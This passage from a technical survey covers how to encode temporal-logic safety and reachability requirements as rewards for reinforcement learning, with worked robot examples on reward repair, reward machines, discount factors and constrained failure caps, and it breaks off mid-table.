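The exponential comes from trying to change the learned behaviour as little as possible. Ghosh and colleagues minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and $P$, which measures how much the two distributions differ, plus a penalty for the remaining violations. With a single rule, the closest distribution with a given share of violations keeps the relative probabilities within the good runs and within the bad runs, and only shifts probability from one group to the other. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the probability of the bad runs goes to zero. Ghosh and colleagues say that the good runs then keep their old probabilities, but this can't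 be quite right, because if the bad runs made up half the probability, the good runs must become twice as likely.

Finally, the program estimates new weights $\theta'$ from $Q$. The features stay the same, so the repaired reward still assigns one number to each state. The method can therefore succeed only if some set of state rewards reproduces $Q$.

Reward Repair takes rules about single runs and aims for every run to satisfy them. For PCTL bounds, the same paper offers *Model Repair*, which uses the 2011 approach of Bartocci and colleagues: an optimizer looks for the smallest change in the transition probabilities that satisfies a nonlinear inequality. An earlier paper by four of the same authors, *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, gives such an inequality for a car that must slow down with probability above 0.8:

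$$0.1817 + 1.67\,p + 0.98\,q - 2\,pq > 0.8.$$

The optimizer returned $p=0.3609$ and $q=0.0601$. As the 2018 paper notes, such an optimizer generally finds a local optimum, so a smaller repair may exist.

### Overtaking a van

Ghosh and colleagues test Reward Repair on a car that has to overtake a van. States S0 to S4 are successive positions in the right lane, and S5 to S9 are positions in the left lane. S2 is a collision with the van, S4 is the end of the manoeuvre, and S10 means the car has left the road or failed to return to the right lane in time. In most positions the car can go forward, move left or move right. The expert drives from S0 to S1, moves left into S6, continues to S8, moves right into S3 and finishes at S4.

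The reward has three features: the lane, the distance from the nearest unsafe state, and whether the car has reached S4.

| | Learned reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the lane | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Weight of the distance from danger | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Weight of the target | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Best action in S0 | left | left |
| Best action in S1 | forward, into the van | left |
| Best action in S8 | forward | right |

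A slightly higher weight on distance was enough to change the action in S1. But the study doesn't test the reweighting of runs. Ghosh and colleagues found the new weights by looking for the smallest change that makes moving left in S1 more valuable than going forward. They had already worked out by hand which action in which state breaks the rule. That is easy with eleven states and one obstacle, but a general method would have to identify the state and action automatically.

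The original policy may already have been safe from the starting position. It moves left in S0. If this takes the car to S5, as the expert's move from S1 to S6 suggests, the car stays in the left lane until S9, moves right into S4 and never visits S1. In that case, the repair would matter only for a car that started in S1 or got there by accident.

### Rules that a state reward can't express

The exponential of a sum is a product, so a state reward multiplies the weight of a run by one factor for each state it visits. For the rule "never enter the pit", this is enough if $\lambda$ is unlimited. The pit gets a factor of 0 and every other state a factor of 1, so a run keeps its weight only if it avoids the pit. The corresponding reward for the pit is minus infinity. In practice a designer would use a very large penalty, although Ghosh and colleagues limit the weight vector to a length of 1.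 (The weights in their car study have a length of 1.3.)

With a finite $\lambda$, the product no longer works. Suppose the robot can climb out of the pit and $\lambda=1$. A run that enters the pit should keep 37% of its weight, whether it falls in once or three times. Runs that avoid the pit should lose nothing, so every other state needs a factor of 1. The pit's factor $c$ would then have to satisfy both $c=0.37$ and $c^3=0.37$, which is impossible. To apply the penalty only once per run, the reward must depend on whether the robot has fallen in before, which takes one bit of memory.

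The designer could instead apply the rule "not in the pit" to each step separately. A state reward can express this for any $\lambda$, but it penalizes the number of falls rather than the probability of falling. A policy that falls three times in 20% of its runs would have a larger expected penalty than one that falls once in 50% of its runs.

Some rules can't be enforced by state rewards without memory, even when $\lambda$ is unlimited. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with a charger at one end and an exit at the other. It must visit the charger before the exit, and it must eventually leave. The run "middle, exit" breaks the rule, so either the middle or the exit needs a factor of 0. But the run "middle, charger, middle, exit" contains both states, so its weight would also be 0 even though it follows the rule.

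A policy that depends only on the robot's position has a related problem, because it must use the same action probabilities on every visit to the middle. If it goes to the charger with probability $c$ and to the exit otherwise, it succeeds with probability $c$ for every $c$ below 1. At $c=1$ the robot moves between the middle and the charger forever, and its success probability drops to 0. At $c=0.99$ it visits the charger 99 times and takes 199 moves to leave, on average. A robot that remembers whether it has charged can always succeed in three moves.

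*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that needs two bits of memory. A robot must recharge without touching lava, and if it steps in water, it must dry off before it recharges. One bit records whether the robot is wet, and the other whether it has ever recharged while wet.

The same paper shows that a learned state reward can be fragile even for the part of this task that needs no memory. With a discount factor of 0.69, the reward led the robot to a charging tile and kept it out of the lava. When one charging tile was removed, the same reward made a path through the lava the most valuable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore infer the rule itself from the demonstrations, because a rule such as "never touch lava", unlike the learned reward, keeps its meaning when the map changes. Their method uses the same exponential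 weighting of whole runs.

### Removing failed runs doesn't remove bad luck

Reweighting has another problem when the environment is random. Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss it, but we can see it in a small calculation of our own. A robot chooses between a safe action, which always succeeds, and a risky one, which fails half the time. In the recordings, both actions are equally common. An unlimited $\lambda$ removes every failed run:

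| Run | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Risky action, success | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Risky action, failure | 1/4 | 0 |

A policy that copies the actions in the remaining runs chooses the risky action with probability 1/3. Half of those attempts fail, so the robot still fails one time in six, although the filtered data contain no failures. No policy can reproduce the filtered data, because the risky action always works in those data.

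Copying the actions in successful runs is a common way to train robots and language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that a policy trained this way imitates the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". He proves that one exact round never lowers the success probability. The gain depends on how strongly the choice of action affects success. In the example above, the success probability rises from 3/4 to 5/6. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and one round closes only 1% of the gap to the better action.

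Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of MDPs, repeating the procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the original policy. If the robot collects new runs with each new policy, its failure probability falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18, and drops below 0.1% after nine rounds. However, an action that never occurs in the first recordings stays at probability 0, however good it is.

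Reward Repair avoids the problem in this example because it fits a reward instead of copying actions. A penalty of $\lambda$ for failure reproduces the reweighted runs, and a planner that maximizes this reward under the true probabilities always chooses the safe action. The problem comes from the formula for $P(U)$, which makes both good choices and good luck more likely. As *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains, such a formula treats the agent as if it could influence the environment's random moves.

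Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, describe the result as an "overly optimistic agent". In their example, wind sometimes pushes a robot off course. Such a model discounts the possibility of slipping, so it doesn't predict that the robot will correct its path after a slip. They acknowledge that the 2017 method for learning rules has the same limitation.

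Their remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and apply the exponential to the expected value of each action. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for failure, the risky action is worth $-\lambda/2$ on average and the safe one 0, so

$$\pi(\text{risky}) = \frac{e^{-\lambda/2}}{1+e^{-\lambda/2}}.$$

At $\lambda=10$ the robot fails about 0.3% of the time. A policy derived from the reweighted runs would still fail about one time in six, and a larger $\lambda$ wouldn't lower that rate.

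Another safeguard is to check the policy that a learned reward produces. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) puts a PCTL model checker inside the learning loop and uses counterexamples to guide the search for a safe policy. The model checker calculates probabilities under the environment's real dynamics, so it includes runs that go wrong by chance.

### An automaton beside the environment

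The general remedy for missing memory is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the run and keeps track of what matters for the rule. A *reward machine* is an automaton of this kind that also gives rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of final states and two functions. One function gives the machine's next state from its current state and the latest events, such as "at the charger", and the other gives the reward.

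For the corridor, the machine starts in "not charged" and follows three rules:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not charged | robot reaches the charger | charged | 0 |
| not charged | robot reaches the exit | failed | 0 |
| charged | robot reaches the exit | done | 1 |

After any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. "Done" is what *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) calls an accepting state, which marks success. "Failed" is a rejecting state, which marks a failure the robot can't undo.

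The learner now works with joint states, each made up of a position and a machine state. This enlarged model is the *product* of the environment and the automaton. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, the probability is the same as before, and the machine's next state follows from the event. Three positions and four machine states give twelve combinations, of which the robot can reach five:

- middle, not charged
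- charger, charged
- middle, charged
- exit, done
- exit, failed

The middle of the corridor is now two joint states, so the policy can go to the charger from the first and to the exit from the second. The reward for reaching the exit is 1 or 0 depending on the machine state, so it is a local reward on the joint states, although it depended on history when the model contained only positions. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of following the rule, by the same identity as for reaching a target.

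The pit needs an even smaller machine. It starts in "not fallen", moves to "fallen" the first time the robot enters the pit, and gives a reward of $-\lambda$ for that move. Later falls add no penalty.

The product also restores the independence that the repair loop depends on, if the designer can set the behaviour in each joint state separately. Improving one state at a time then leads to the best policy again. But if the policy receives only the position as input, the two visits to the middle still share a parameter, even with the correct reward.

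A finite machine can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe. Reward machines can't express "visit the charger exactly as often as the loading bay", because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Time limits need a clock as well as states. For signal temporal logic, Bozkurt and colleagues use automata with one clock, and the learner's memory is a list of automaton states with clock readings.

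### Endless runs, larger models and rare rewards

The charger rule has a last step at which the machine can give a reward, but a patrol rule such as "visit the charger again and again, forever" has none, because no finite part of a run determines whether the rule is satisfied. An automaton for such a rule accepts a run if the run takes it through an accepting state infinitely often, which is called a *Büchi condition*.

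A reward of 1 for each accepting visit favors frequent visits, but frequency isn't part of the rule. Suppose one policy breaks down before its first visit to the charger in half of its runs and visits it every second step in the other half. Another policy never breaks down and visits every tenth step. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.25 per step compared with 0.1, but it follows the rule with probability 0.5, while the second follows it with probability 1.

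*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that an earlier scheme, which took its rewards directly from another type of automaton, can also go wrong. The paper instead turns the Büchi condition into a reachability problem. Each accepting visit gives the run a small chance of moving to an extra target state, and only the target earns a reward. A run that keeps visiting accepting states reaches the target with certainty, but if the chance is 0.01, it needs 100 visits on average. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) identifies this delay as the method's main drawback, because training then requires long episodes. Average rewards can also work if the reward machine is more elaborate than one that rewards each visit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) constructs reward machines for which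 every policy with the best long-run average is also optimal for the formula. Discounted rewards on the product raise a separate problem, which the next case examines.

The product can also become very large. A robot that must visit ten places in any order has to remember which ones it has already visited, and there are 1,024 possibilities. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues avoided products in their earlier paper because the number of states often grows exponentially. An automaton keeps only the information the rule requires. Storing the complete history would take even more states, since two actions over 20 steps already give about a million sequences.

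A third difficulty is that the machine may give a reward only once, at the end of the task, as in the 20-step procedure. The learner can reduce this problem by using the machine's rules to work out what a move would have earned in a different machine state. If the robot goes straight to the exit without charging, the run fails, but the same move would have earned 1 if the machine had been in "charged", and the learner can learn from that hypothetical experience too. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method, and *Do It for HER* (2026) combines it with another that treats a state the robot did reach as if it had been the goal. The hypothetical experience doesn't come from the current policy, so the method suits an ordinary policy gradient less well than algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from any experience.

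Rewarding a learner for progress through the automaton can lead it to the wrong subgoal. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Suguman Bansal, describes a building with nine rooms in which a robot must first reach either of two corners and then a third. An obstacle makes one of the first two corners harder to reach, so learners that follow progress rewards go to the other, which has no direct path to the third. A method that Bansal developed with three colleagues uses the structure of the formula to divide the task into stages. It learns a separate policy for each stage and then plans a route through the stages, so it can choose the harder first corner when that makes the rest of the task easier.

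## Reaching a goal under discounted reward

The expected sum of rewards equals the probability of reaching a goal only if rewards are not discounted, but most reinforcement learning algorithms discount them. Without discounting, however, a learner can compute every value correctly and still choose a policy that never reaches the goal.

### Waiting forever at no cost

Suppose a robot has two actions at the start. "Go" always takes it to the goal, and "wait" leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, without discounting. Going is worth 1, and so is waiting, because the robot can still go at the next step. A *greedy* policy chooses an action with the highest value in each state, so here it can choose either. If it chooses to wait, the robot never reaches the goal, because it stays in the same state and the policy makes the same choice at every step.

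Both values are correct if the robot acts optimally from the next step on. But waiting is worth 1 only if the robot eventually takes the step it is delaying, and under the greedy policy it keeps putting that step off.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind and constructs policies that avoid the delay. These policies use a timer that counts down at every step, and the robot must complete its task before the time runs out. The timer starts at the shortest time that still allows the best possible result, which is one step in this example. With one step left, going succeeds and waiting fails, so the two are no longer tied. If a task has several parts, the policy switches to the values for the remaining parts after completing each one. The paper proves that such policies are optimal for a large class of formulas, including nested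 "until" formulas and some conditions that must hold forever.

Their proofs assume that every action has only one possible outcome, and they use a graded score for success, as in signal temporal logic. In a random environment there may be no shortest time. For example, the robot that creeps towards its charger arrives within $k$ moves with probability $0.95\,(1-0.6^k)$, which is below 0.95 for every $k$. A policy can still avoid endless waiting in such an environment, but it has to choose, among the actions with the best value, one that might bring the robot closer to the goal.

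Waiting loops also make the values harder to compute. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, keep a lower and an upper bound on each state's value and tighten them round by round. In a loop that the robot never has to leave, the bounds start at 0 and 1 and can stay there, because each state takes its bounds from the others. Merging the loop into a single state and keeping only the actions that leave it fixes this. In the example above, the merge removes "wait".

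*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience. If every value starts at 1 and rewards aren't discounted, Q-learning can't lower any of them. Even a pit with no way out keeps the value 1, because every step there leads back to a state valued at 1.

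Policy gradient has difficulty here because the objective is flat. Suppose the robot waits with probability $w$ at each step. It reaches the goal with probability 1 for every $w$ below 1, and with probability 0 at $w=1$. The gradient is therefore 0 for every $w$ below 1, so gradient updates don't reduce waiting, even when $w$ is close to 1.

### Two routes to the same goal

A discount factor $\gamma$ breaks the tie, because going immediately is still worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth only $\gamma$. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when every action has only one possible outcome, the best discounted value is positive exactly where the robot can reach the goal safely, and shrinks by a constant factor for each step of the quickest safe route. In this deterministic case, the best policy under any discount factor therefore reaches the goal by the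 quickest safe route.

When outcomes are random, the quickest route may not be the most reliable. Suppose that one route takes a single step and succeeds with probability 0.9, while another takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The short route has a discounted reward of 0.9 and the long one $\gamma^{19}$. The long route comes out ahead only if

$$\gamma^{19} > 0.9, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > 0.9^{1/19} \approx 0.9945.$$

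With $\gamma=0.99$, the long route has a discounted value of 0.83, so the best discounted policy takes the short one. This policy would violate a requirement to arrive with probability at least 0.95, while the long route would satisfy it because it always arrives.

The problem here comes from the objective, which ranks the routes in the wrong order, and not from local search. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$, the discounted reward is linear in $q$, so gradient ascent finds its maximum from any starting point.

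The discounted reward is the probability that the robot would arrive if it also broke down with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, this hypothetical breakdown risk adds up to 17% on the long route, more than the real risk of 10% on the short one.

The required $\gamma$ depends on how reliable the short route is and how long the certain one takes:

| Success probability of the one-step route | $\gamma$ needed if the certain route takes 20 steps | $\gamma$ needed if it takes 200 steps |
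|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9945 | 0.99947 |
| 0.99 | 0.99947 | 0.99995 |
| 0.999 | 0.99995 | 0.999995 |

A learner has no access to these properties of its environment before training, so it can't determine which $\gamma$ is high enough. For the robot with the charger and the pit, always creeping has a higher discounted reward than always driving only if $\gamma$ is above 0.963.

A designer could try to correct the ranking with a penalty for failure. With a penalty of 1, the short route is worth 0.8, and $\gamma=0.99$ is enough to make the 20-step route better. But if the certain route takes 40 steps, it is worth only 0.68, and the short route ranks higher again.

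### Why no discounted reward fits every environment

In their 2021 framework, Alur and colleagues prove that every choice of rewards and discount factor has this weakness. They consider translations that take the states, the actions and a formula, and return a reward machine with a discount factor. A translation can't use the transition probabilities, because the learner isn't given them. It *preserves optimality* if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula.

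The theorem states that no such translation exists for reachability. LTL includes reachability, so no translation can work for all LTL formulas either. The proof uses a robot with two actions. The direct action reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise fails permanently. The slow action leads to a waiting room, which the robot leaves for the goal with probability $\delta$ at each step.

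1. If $p=1$ and $\delta=0$, the direct action always succeeds and the slow one never does. A valid reward must therefore give the direct action a higher discounted total, by some margin.
2. Because of the discount, all rewards after some step $t$ add up to less than half of that margin.
3. Now raise $\delta$ slightly above 0, so that the robot almost certainly spends its first $t$ steps in the waiting room, and lower $p$ slightly below 1. Neither total changes enough to reverse the order.
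4. The slow action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the direct one only with probability $p$, but the reward still favours the direct action.

For example, take a reward of 1 for arrival, with $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.9$ and $\delta=0.001$. The slow action is certain to succeed, but its discounted reward is only 0.09. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 increases this to 0.909, slightly more than the direct action's reward. If $\delta$ is then reduced to 0.00001, the slow action's reward falls back to 0.09.

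The proof doesn't assume that the reward machine is finite, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the complete history. No amount of memory therefore helps here, unlike in the previous case, where an automaton solved the problem by supplying the missing memory. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety, where the robot must avoid certain states forever.

The theorem shows that for any reward and $\gamma$ fixed before the environment is chosen, there is an environment in which they fail. Discounting may still work in a given environment if $\gamma$ is chosen to suit it. In the example with two routes, a $\gamma$ of 0.995 is enough.

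### Changing the environment as well as the reward

The theorem covers an unmodified environment, but the designer can also train the robot in a modified one, such as the product of the original with an automaton. Alur and colleagues call such a construction a *step-wise sampling-based reduction* if a program can simulate the modified environment without knowing the original's transition probabilities, using at most one original step for each modified step. The reduction also includes a rule for turning a policy in the modified environment into one for the original.

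A learner usually finds only a near-optimal policy in the modified environment, and the designer needs to know that this policy is also near-optimal in the original. A reduction is *robust* if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the original task, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon'$ in the modified one such that every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of the best discounted reward translates into one within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust reduction from safety to discounted reward exists, even if $\varepsilon'$ can depend on the unknown transition probabilities. A looser definition of robustness therefore wouldn't easily avoid the result.

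The counterexample relies on the fact that a tiny change in an environment's probabilities can change a policy's probability of satisfying a property from 1 to 0. In one version, a robot must stay safe forever, and it can either stay in a safe place or leave for an unsafe one. The best policy is to stay, which succeeds with probability 1. If the probabilities change by one in a million, staying fails with probability 0.000001 at each step, so a robot that stays forever is certain to fail eventually. Leaving then has a 0.000001 probability of reaching a place that is safe forever, so the best policy is to leave at once. That policy always fails in the original environment.

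The change hardly affects discounted reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, steps after the first thousand have almost no weight, and the robot has only a 0.1% chance of failing within the first thousand. "Robust" also describes objectives of this kind, for which the best policy in a slightly wrong model is nearly best in the true one.

The proof combines these two facts. A reduction can't use the transition probabilities, so it modifies both environments in the same way, and the modified versions differ as little as the originals. Because discounted reward is robust, the best policy for the second modified environment is nearly best for the first modified one. A robust reduction would have to turn that policy into one that is both nearly best for the first original environment and best for the second, which is impossible because the first requires staying and the second requires leaving.

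Alur and colleagues also state the result for reachability, but they write out the proof only for safety. The waiting room is an example of the reachability case. The slow action never reaches the goal at $\delta=0$ but reaches it with probability 1 at $\delta=0.000001$. The best policy for $\delta=0.000001$ therefore has no chance of reaching the goal at $\delta=0$.

The second theorem extends to reductions that take a bounded number of original steps per modified step, but Alur and colleagues leave open whether an unbounded number would help. They also don't rule out schemes with a parameter that someone has to fit to the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they describe them as "ruling out any reduction between the two problem classes".

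### Discount factors close enough to 1

Bozkurt and colleagues show that a suitable discount factor exists for any one environment with finitely many states. Only finitely many policies always choose the same action in the same state, so their satisfaction probabilities have a smallest nonzero gap. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, each policy's discounted value approaches its satisfaction probability. Once every policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half this gap, the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

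The gap between the two routes is 0.1, so the argument requires $\gamma^{19}>0.95$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.9973. This is slightly higher than the 0.9945 that is necessary. A designer can calculate either number only by knowing the success probabilities and the length of the route, and a designer who knows those doesn't need to learn which route is better.

Bozkurt and colleagues apply the argument to endless tasks, in which the robot must visit an automaton's accepting states again and again. Their scheme has two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_B$. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. A run that is always in accepting states collects

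$$(1-\gamma_B)\,(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\cdots) = 1.$$

A run that visits accepting states only $k$ times collects at most $1-\gamma_B^k$. To keep this bound small for large $k$, $\gamma_B$ has to approach 1. Discounting between visits must also have little effect, so $1-\gamma$ has to shrink faster than $1-\gamma_B$. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected total then approaches the satisfaction probability for every policy that depends only on the current state of the product.

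In the previous case, the patrol policy that breaks down in half of its runs ranked higher than the reliable one under a reward of 1 per visit. The scheme can correct this ranking. With $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, as in the experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, the unreliable policy is worth about 0.50 and the reliable one 0.99. But if the reliable policy needed 2,000 steps between visits instead of ten, it would be worth only 0.34 and would again rank below the unreliable one.

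The experiments used Q-learning on small grids where the robot slips sideways in 20% of its moves. In one task, the shortest route to a safe resting place carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy took a longer route that was almost certain to succeed. Learning it took 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, even though the product had only 80 states. In the other task, a robot had to look after a baby, return to its charger and call an adult if the baby woke up. The product had 940 states, and the robot learned a suitable policy from episodes of 1,000 steps.

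State-dependent discounting is closely related to the scheme by Hahn and colleagues, in which each accepting visit has a small chance of moving the run to an extra target state. Alur and colleagues show how to replace several discount factors with the largest one. Wherever the original factor was lower, the run has some chance of entering a dead end, and the remaining rewards increase slightly to compensate. With the numbers above, about 1% of accepting visits would lead to the dead end.

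The scheme by Hahn and colleagues finds the best policy if the chance of moving to the target is small enough, but how small depends on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues report that users simply choose a small default. A later variant gives rewards more often and discounts only the steps that earn one. Its guarantee is similar, but waiting between rewards isn't discounted, so waiting and going can again have equal value.

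Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, address a related problem, in which a robot must visit several places repeatedly. Their automaton records which places the robot has visited in the current round, so it can give a reward for each place instead of one per round. The guarantee again requires a discount factor "sufficiently close to one". They also count a formula as satisfied if the probability of satisfying it is above 0, which is a far weaker requirement than a bound such as 0.95.

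Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose the parameters the guarantees depend on, and because the algorithms need too many samples.

### Average reward instead of discounted reward

The long-run average reward per step avoids the choice of $\gamma$, at least in the objective. For reachability, the reward machine gives 0 until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 for a run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 for any other. Alur and colleagues prove that the expected average equals the reachability probability for every policy. The two routes therefore have expected averages of 0.9 and 1, matching their probabilities of reaching the goal. For safety, the machine gives 1 per step until the robot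 enters a forbidden state.

Endless tasks are harder to reward correctly. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that observes only whether the robot is at the charger can correctly reward "visit the charger again and again" in every environment. For any such machine, there is an environment where a policy that never fails visits the charger so rarely that it earns less on average than a policy that visits constantly but has a small chance of breaking down at the start.

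*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this result by building a machine for the particular states and actions of the environment. The machine also needs memory. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car stays at home forever, so its average reward is its reward per step at home. A car that never visits the station has the same average. A reward without memory cannot distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that counts the visits can give a reward of 1 per step after the first visit and 0 after a second.

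The general construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer can then find regions of the product where the robot can remain forever while satisfying the formula. Within these, the paper selects smaller regions with one fixed action in each state, chosen so that a robot that follows these actions forever satisfies the formula. Only robots that eventually keep to one of these smaller regions earn an average reward of 1. Giving a reward of 1 for every step in the larger regions would not be enough, because the robot might settle in one corner and never visit the charger again. Another construction works even when the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible.

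These machines preserve optimality, which no discounted reward does, but a learner still has to find a policy with the best average reward. The paper's algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. It converges to the best policy in the limit, but the learner can never be sure that it has come close enough, for reasons given in the case on samples.

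Palasamudram and colleagues object that nobody has implemented this algorithm and that its sequence of discount factors does not show when the policy becomes optimal. Their own method works with reachability directly and uses no rewards. At stage $k$, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $2^{-k}$. It collects enough runs to find a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. Once the assumption is true and $2^{-k}$ is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best must be optimal.

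With the two routes, the smallest transition probability and the gap are both 0.1, so both conditions hold from stage 4, where $2^{-k}$ is 1/16. The chance that any stage from then on returns the wrong route is at most $1/16+1/32+\cdots = 1/8$. But the learner can't tell when the conditions start to hold. The method also estimates the probability of every transition separately, so it doesn't carry over directly to large environments where a neural network chooses the actions.

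### What a high discount factor does to policy gradient

A $\gamma$ near 1 can make policy gradient learning either easier or harder, as the number of runs needed in the two small examples shows. We assume that the learner currently chooses each action half the time and, to reduce noise, subtracts the average return from each run's return, as policy gradient methods commonly do. In the waiting example, we also assume that "go" succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 1, so that luck affects the returns. The table gives the number of runs at which the typical sampling error is as large as the slope. A reliable estimate takes several times as many.

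| $\gamma$ | Route favoured by the slope | Runs needed, two routes | Runs needed, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | short, risky | 33 | 540 |
| 0.995 | long, certain | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| 0.999 | long, certain | 27 | 55,000 |
| 0.9999 | long, certain | 19 | 5.6 million |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a few dozen runs are enough to point the learner towards the wrong route. Just above the threshold, the slope has the right sign, but the two routes are worth 0.909 and 0.9, and the learner needs thousands of runs to detect such a small difference. A higher $\gamma$ makes the difference easier to detect.

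The waiting example gets harder instead. The slope against waiting shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, while the noise from lucky and unlucky runs stays about the same. Each time $1-\gamma$ falls by a factor of ten, the learner needs about a hundred times as many runs to detect this slope. This matters little if the robot waits only a step or two, since the requirement has no time limit. But until the learner has enough runs, noisy updates can push the policy towards more waiting as easily as towards less.

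Tasks with rewards at many steps have another source of noise. If each step's reward has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the discounted sum has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. This is about $5\sigma^2$ at $\gamma=0.9$, $50\sigma^2$ at 0.99 and $500\sigma^2$ at 0.999.

The runs also have to be longer. To leave out less than 1% of the total weight, a run needs about 460 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,600 at 0.999. At 0.99999, the factor that Bozkurt and colleagues use between accepting visits, it would need about 460,000. Their episodes could be much shorter because Q-learning updates its values after every step, using its current estimate for the next state. A policy gradient method that relies on complete returns can't do this. An actor-critic method can, but its critic introduces errors.

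The general guarantees also become weaker. For ordinary policy gradient, the bound by Agarwal and colleagues on the number of updates needed has $(1-\gamma)^6$ in the denominator. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.995 therefore multiplies the bound by about a million, even with exact gradients and an unchanged mismatch coefficient. For natural policy gradient, the factor is 100. These factors apply to upper bounds, so actual training may slow down far less.

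## Earning reward under a cap on the probability of failure

Robots usually have a purpose besides staying safe, such as finishing quickly or delivering many parcels. The safety requirement then caps how often the robot may fail while pursuing that purpose. Even in a task with one step, no discounting and nothing to remember, no local reward makes the right policy the only optimal one.

### A single decision

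Suppose a robot makes one choice and then stops. Action A earns a reward of 1 but fails with probability 0.2, and action B earns 0 and never fails. The failure probability must be at most 0.1. If the robot picks A with probability $p$, it earns $p$ on average and fails with probability $0.2p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.5. The best permitted policy picks A or B with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average.

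Now replace the cap with a penalty $c$ for failing. The expected total becomes $p\,(1-0.2c)$.

| Penalty | Best policy | Average earnings before the penalty | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | always A | 1 | 0.2 |
| exactly 5 | every mixture | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 0.2 |
| above 5 | always B | 0 | 0 |

A penalty $c$ below 5 gives a policy that breaks the cap, and a penalty above 5 gives one that earns nothing. A policy gradient learner follows a slope of $1-0.2c$ at every $p$, so the learner ends at "always A" with a penalty of 4.9 and at "always B" with 5.1. At exactly 5 the slope is 0, and the learner keeps its initial mixture or drifts with the sampling noise.

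### Which policies a local reward can make optimal

Other local rewards do no better than a penalty for failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe which sets of policies can be optimal under a reward that depends only on the current state and action. In a finite MDP with discounted rewards where every policy visits every state, such a reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and the optimal policies are those that use only these actions. In the one-decision task, the optimal policies can therefore be only "always A", only "always B", or all mixtures of the two. No such reward can make the fair coin the only optimal policy, or make the mixtures up to $p=0.5$ optimal without the rest. For the same reason, no such reward can separate the robot's mixtures of driving and creeping at $q=0.375$, as the introduction claimed.

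*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the related question of whether a reward can rank every policy on a designer's list of acceptable policies above every policy not on the list. The paper considers only deterministic policies in a finite environment, compares their values from one starting state, and treats the discount factor as part of the environment. It doesn't consider how hard the reward is to learn from.

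Even then, some lists have no suitable reward. Suppose two states have the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. In the simplest version, every run visits the first state and then the second, whatever the robot does. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the discounted rewards in the second.

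| Action in first state | Action in second state | Acceptable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | $a_1+b_2$ |
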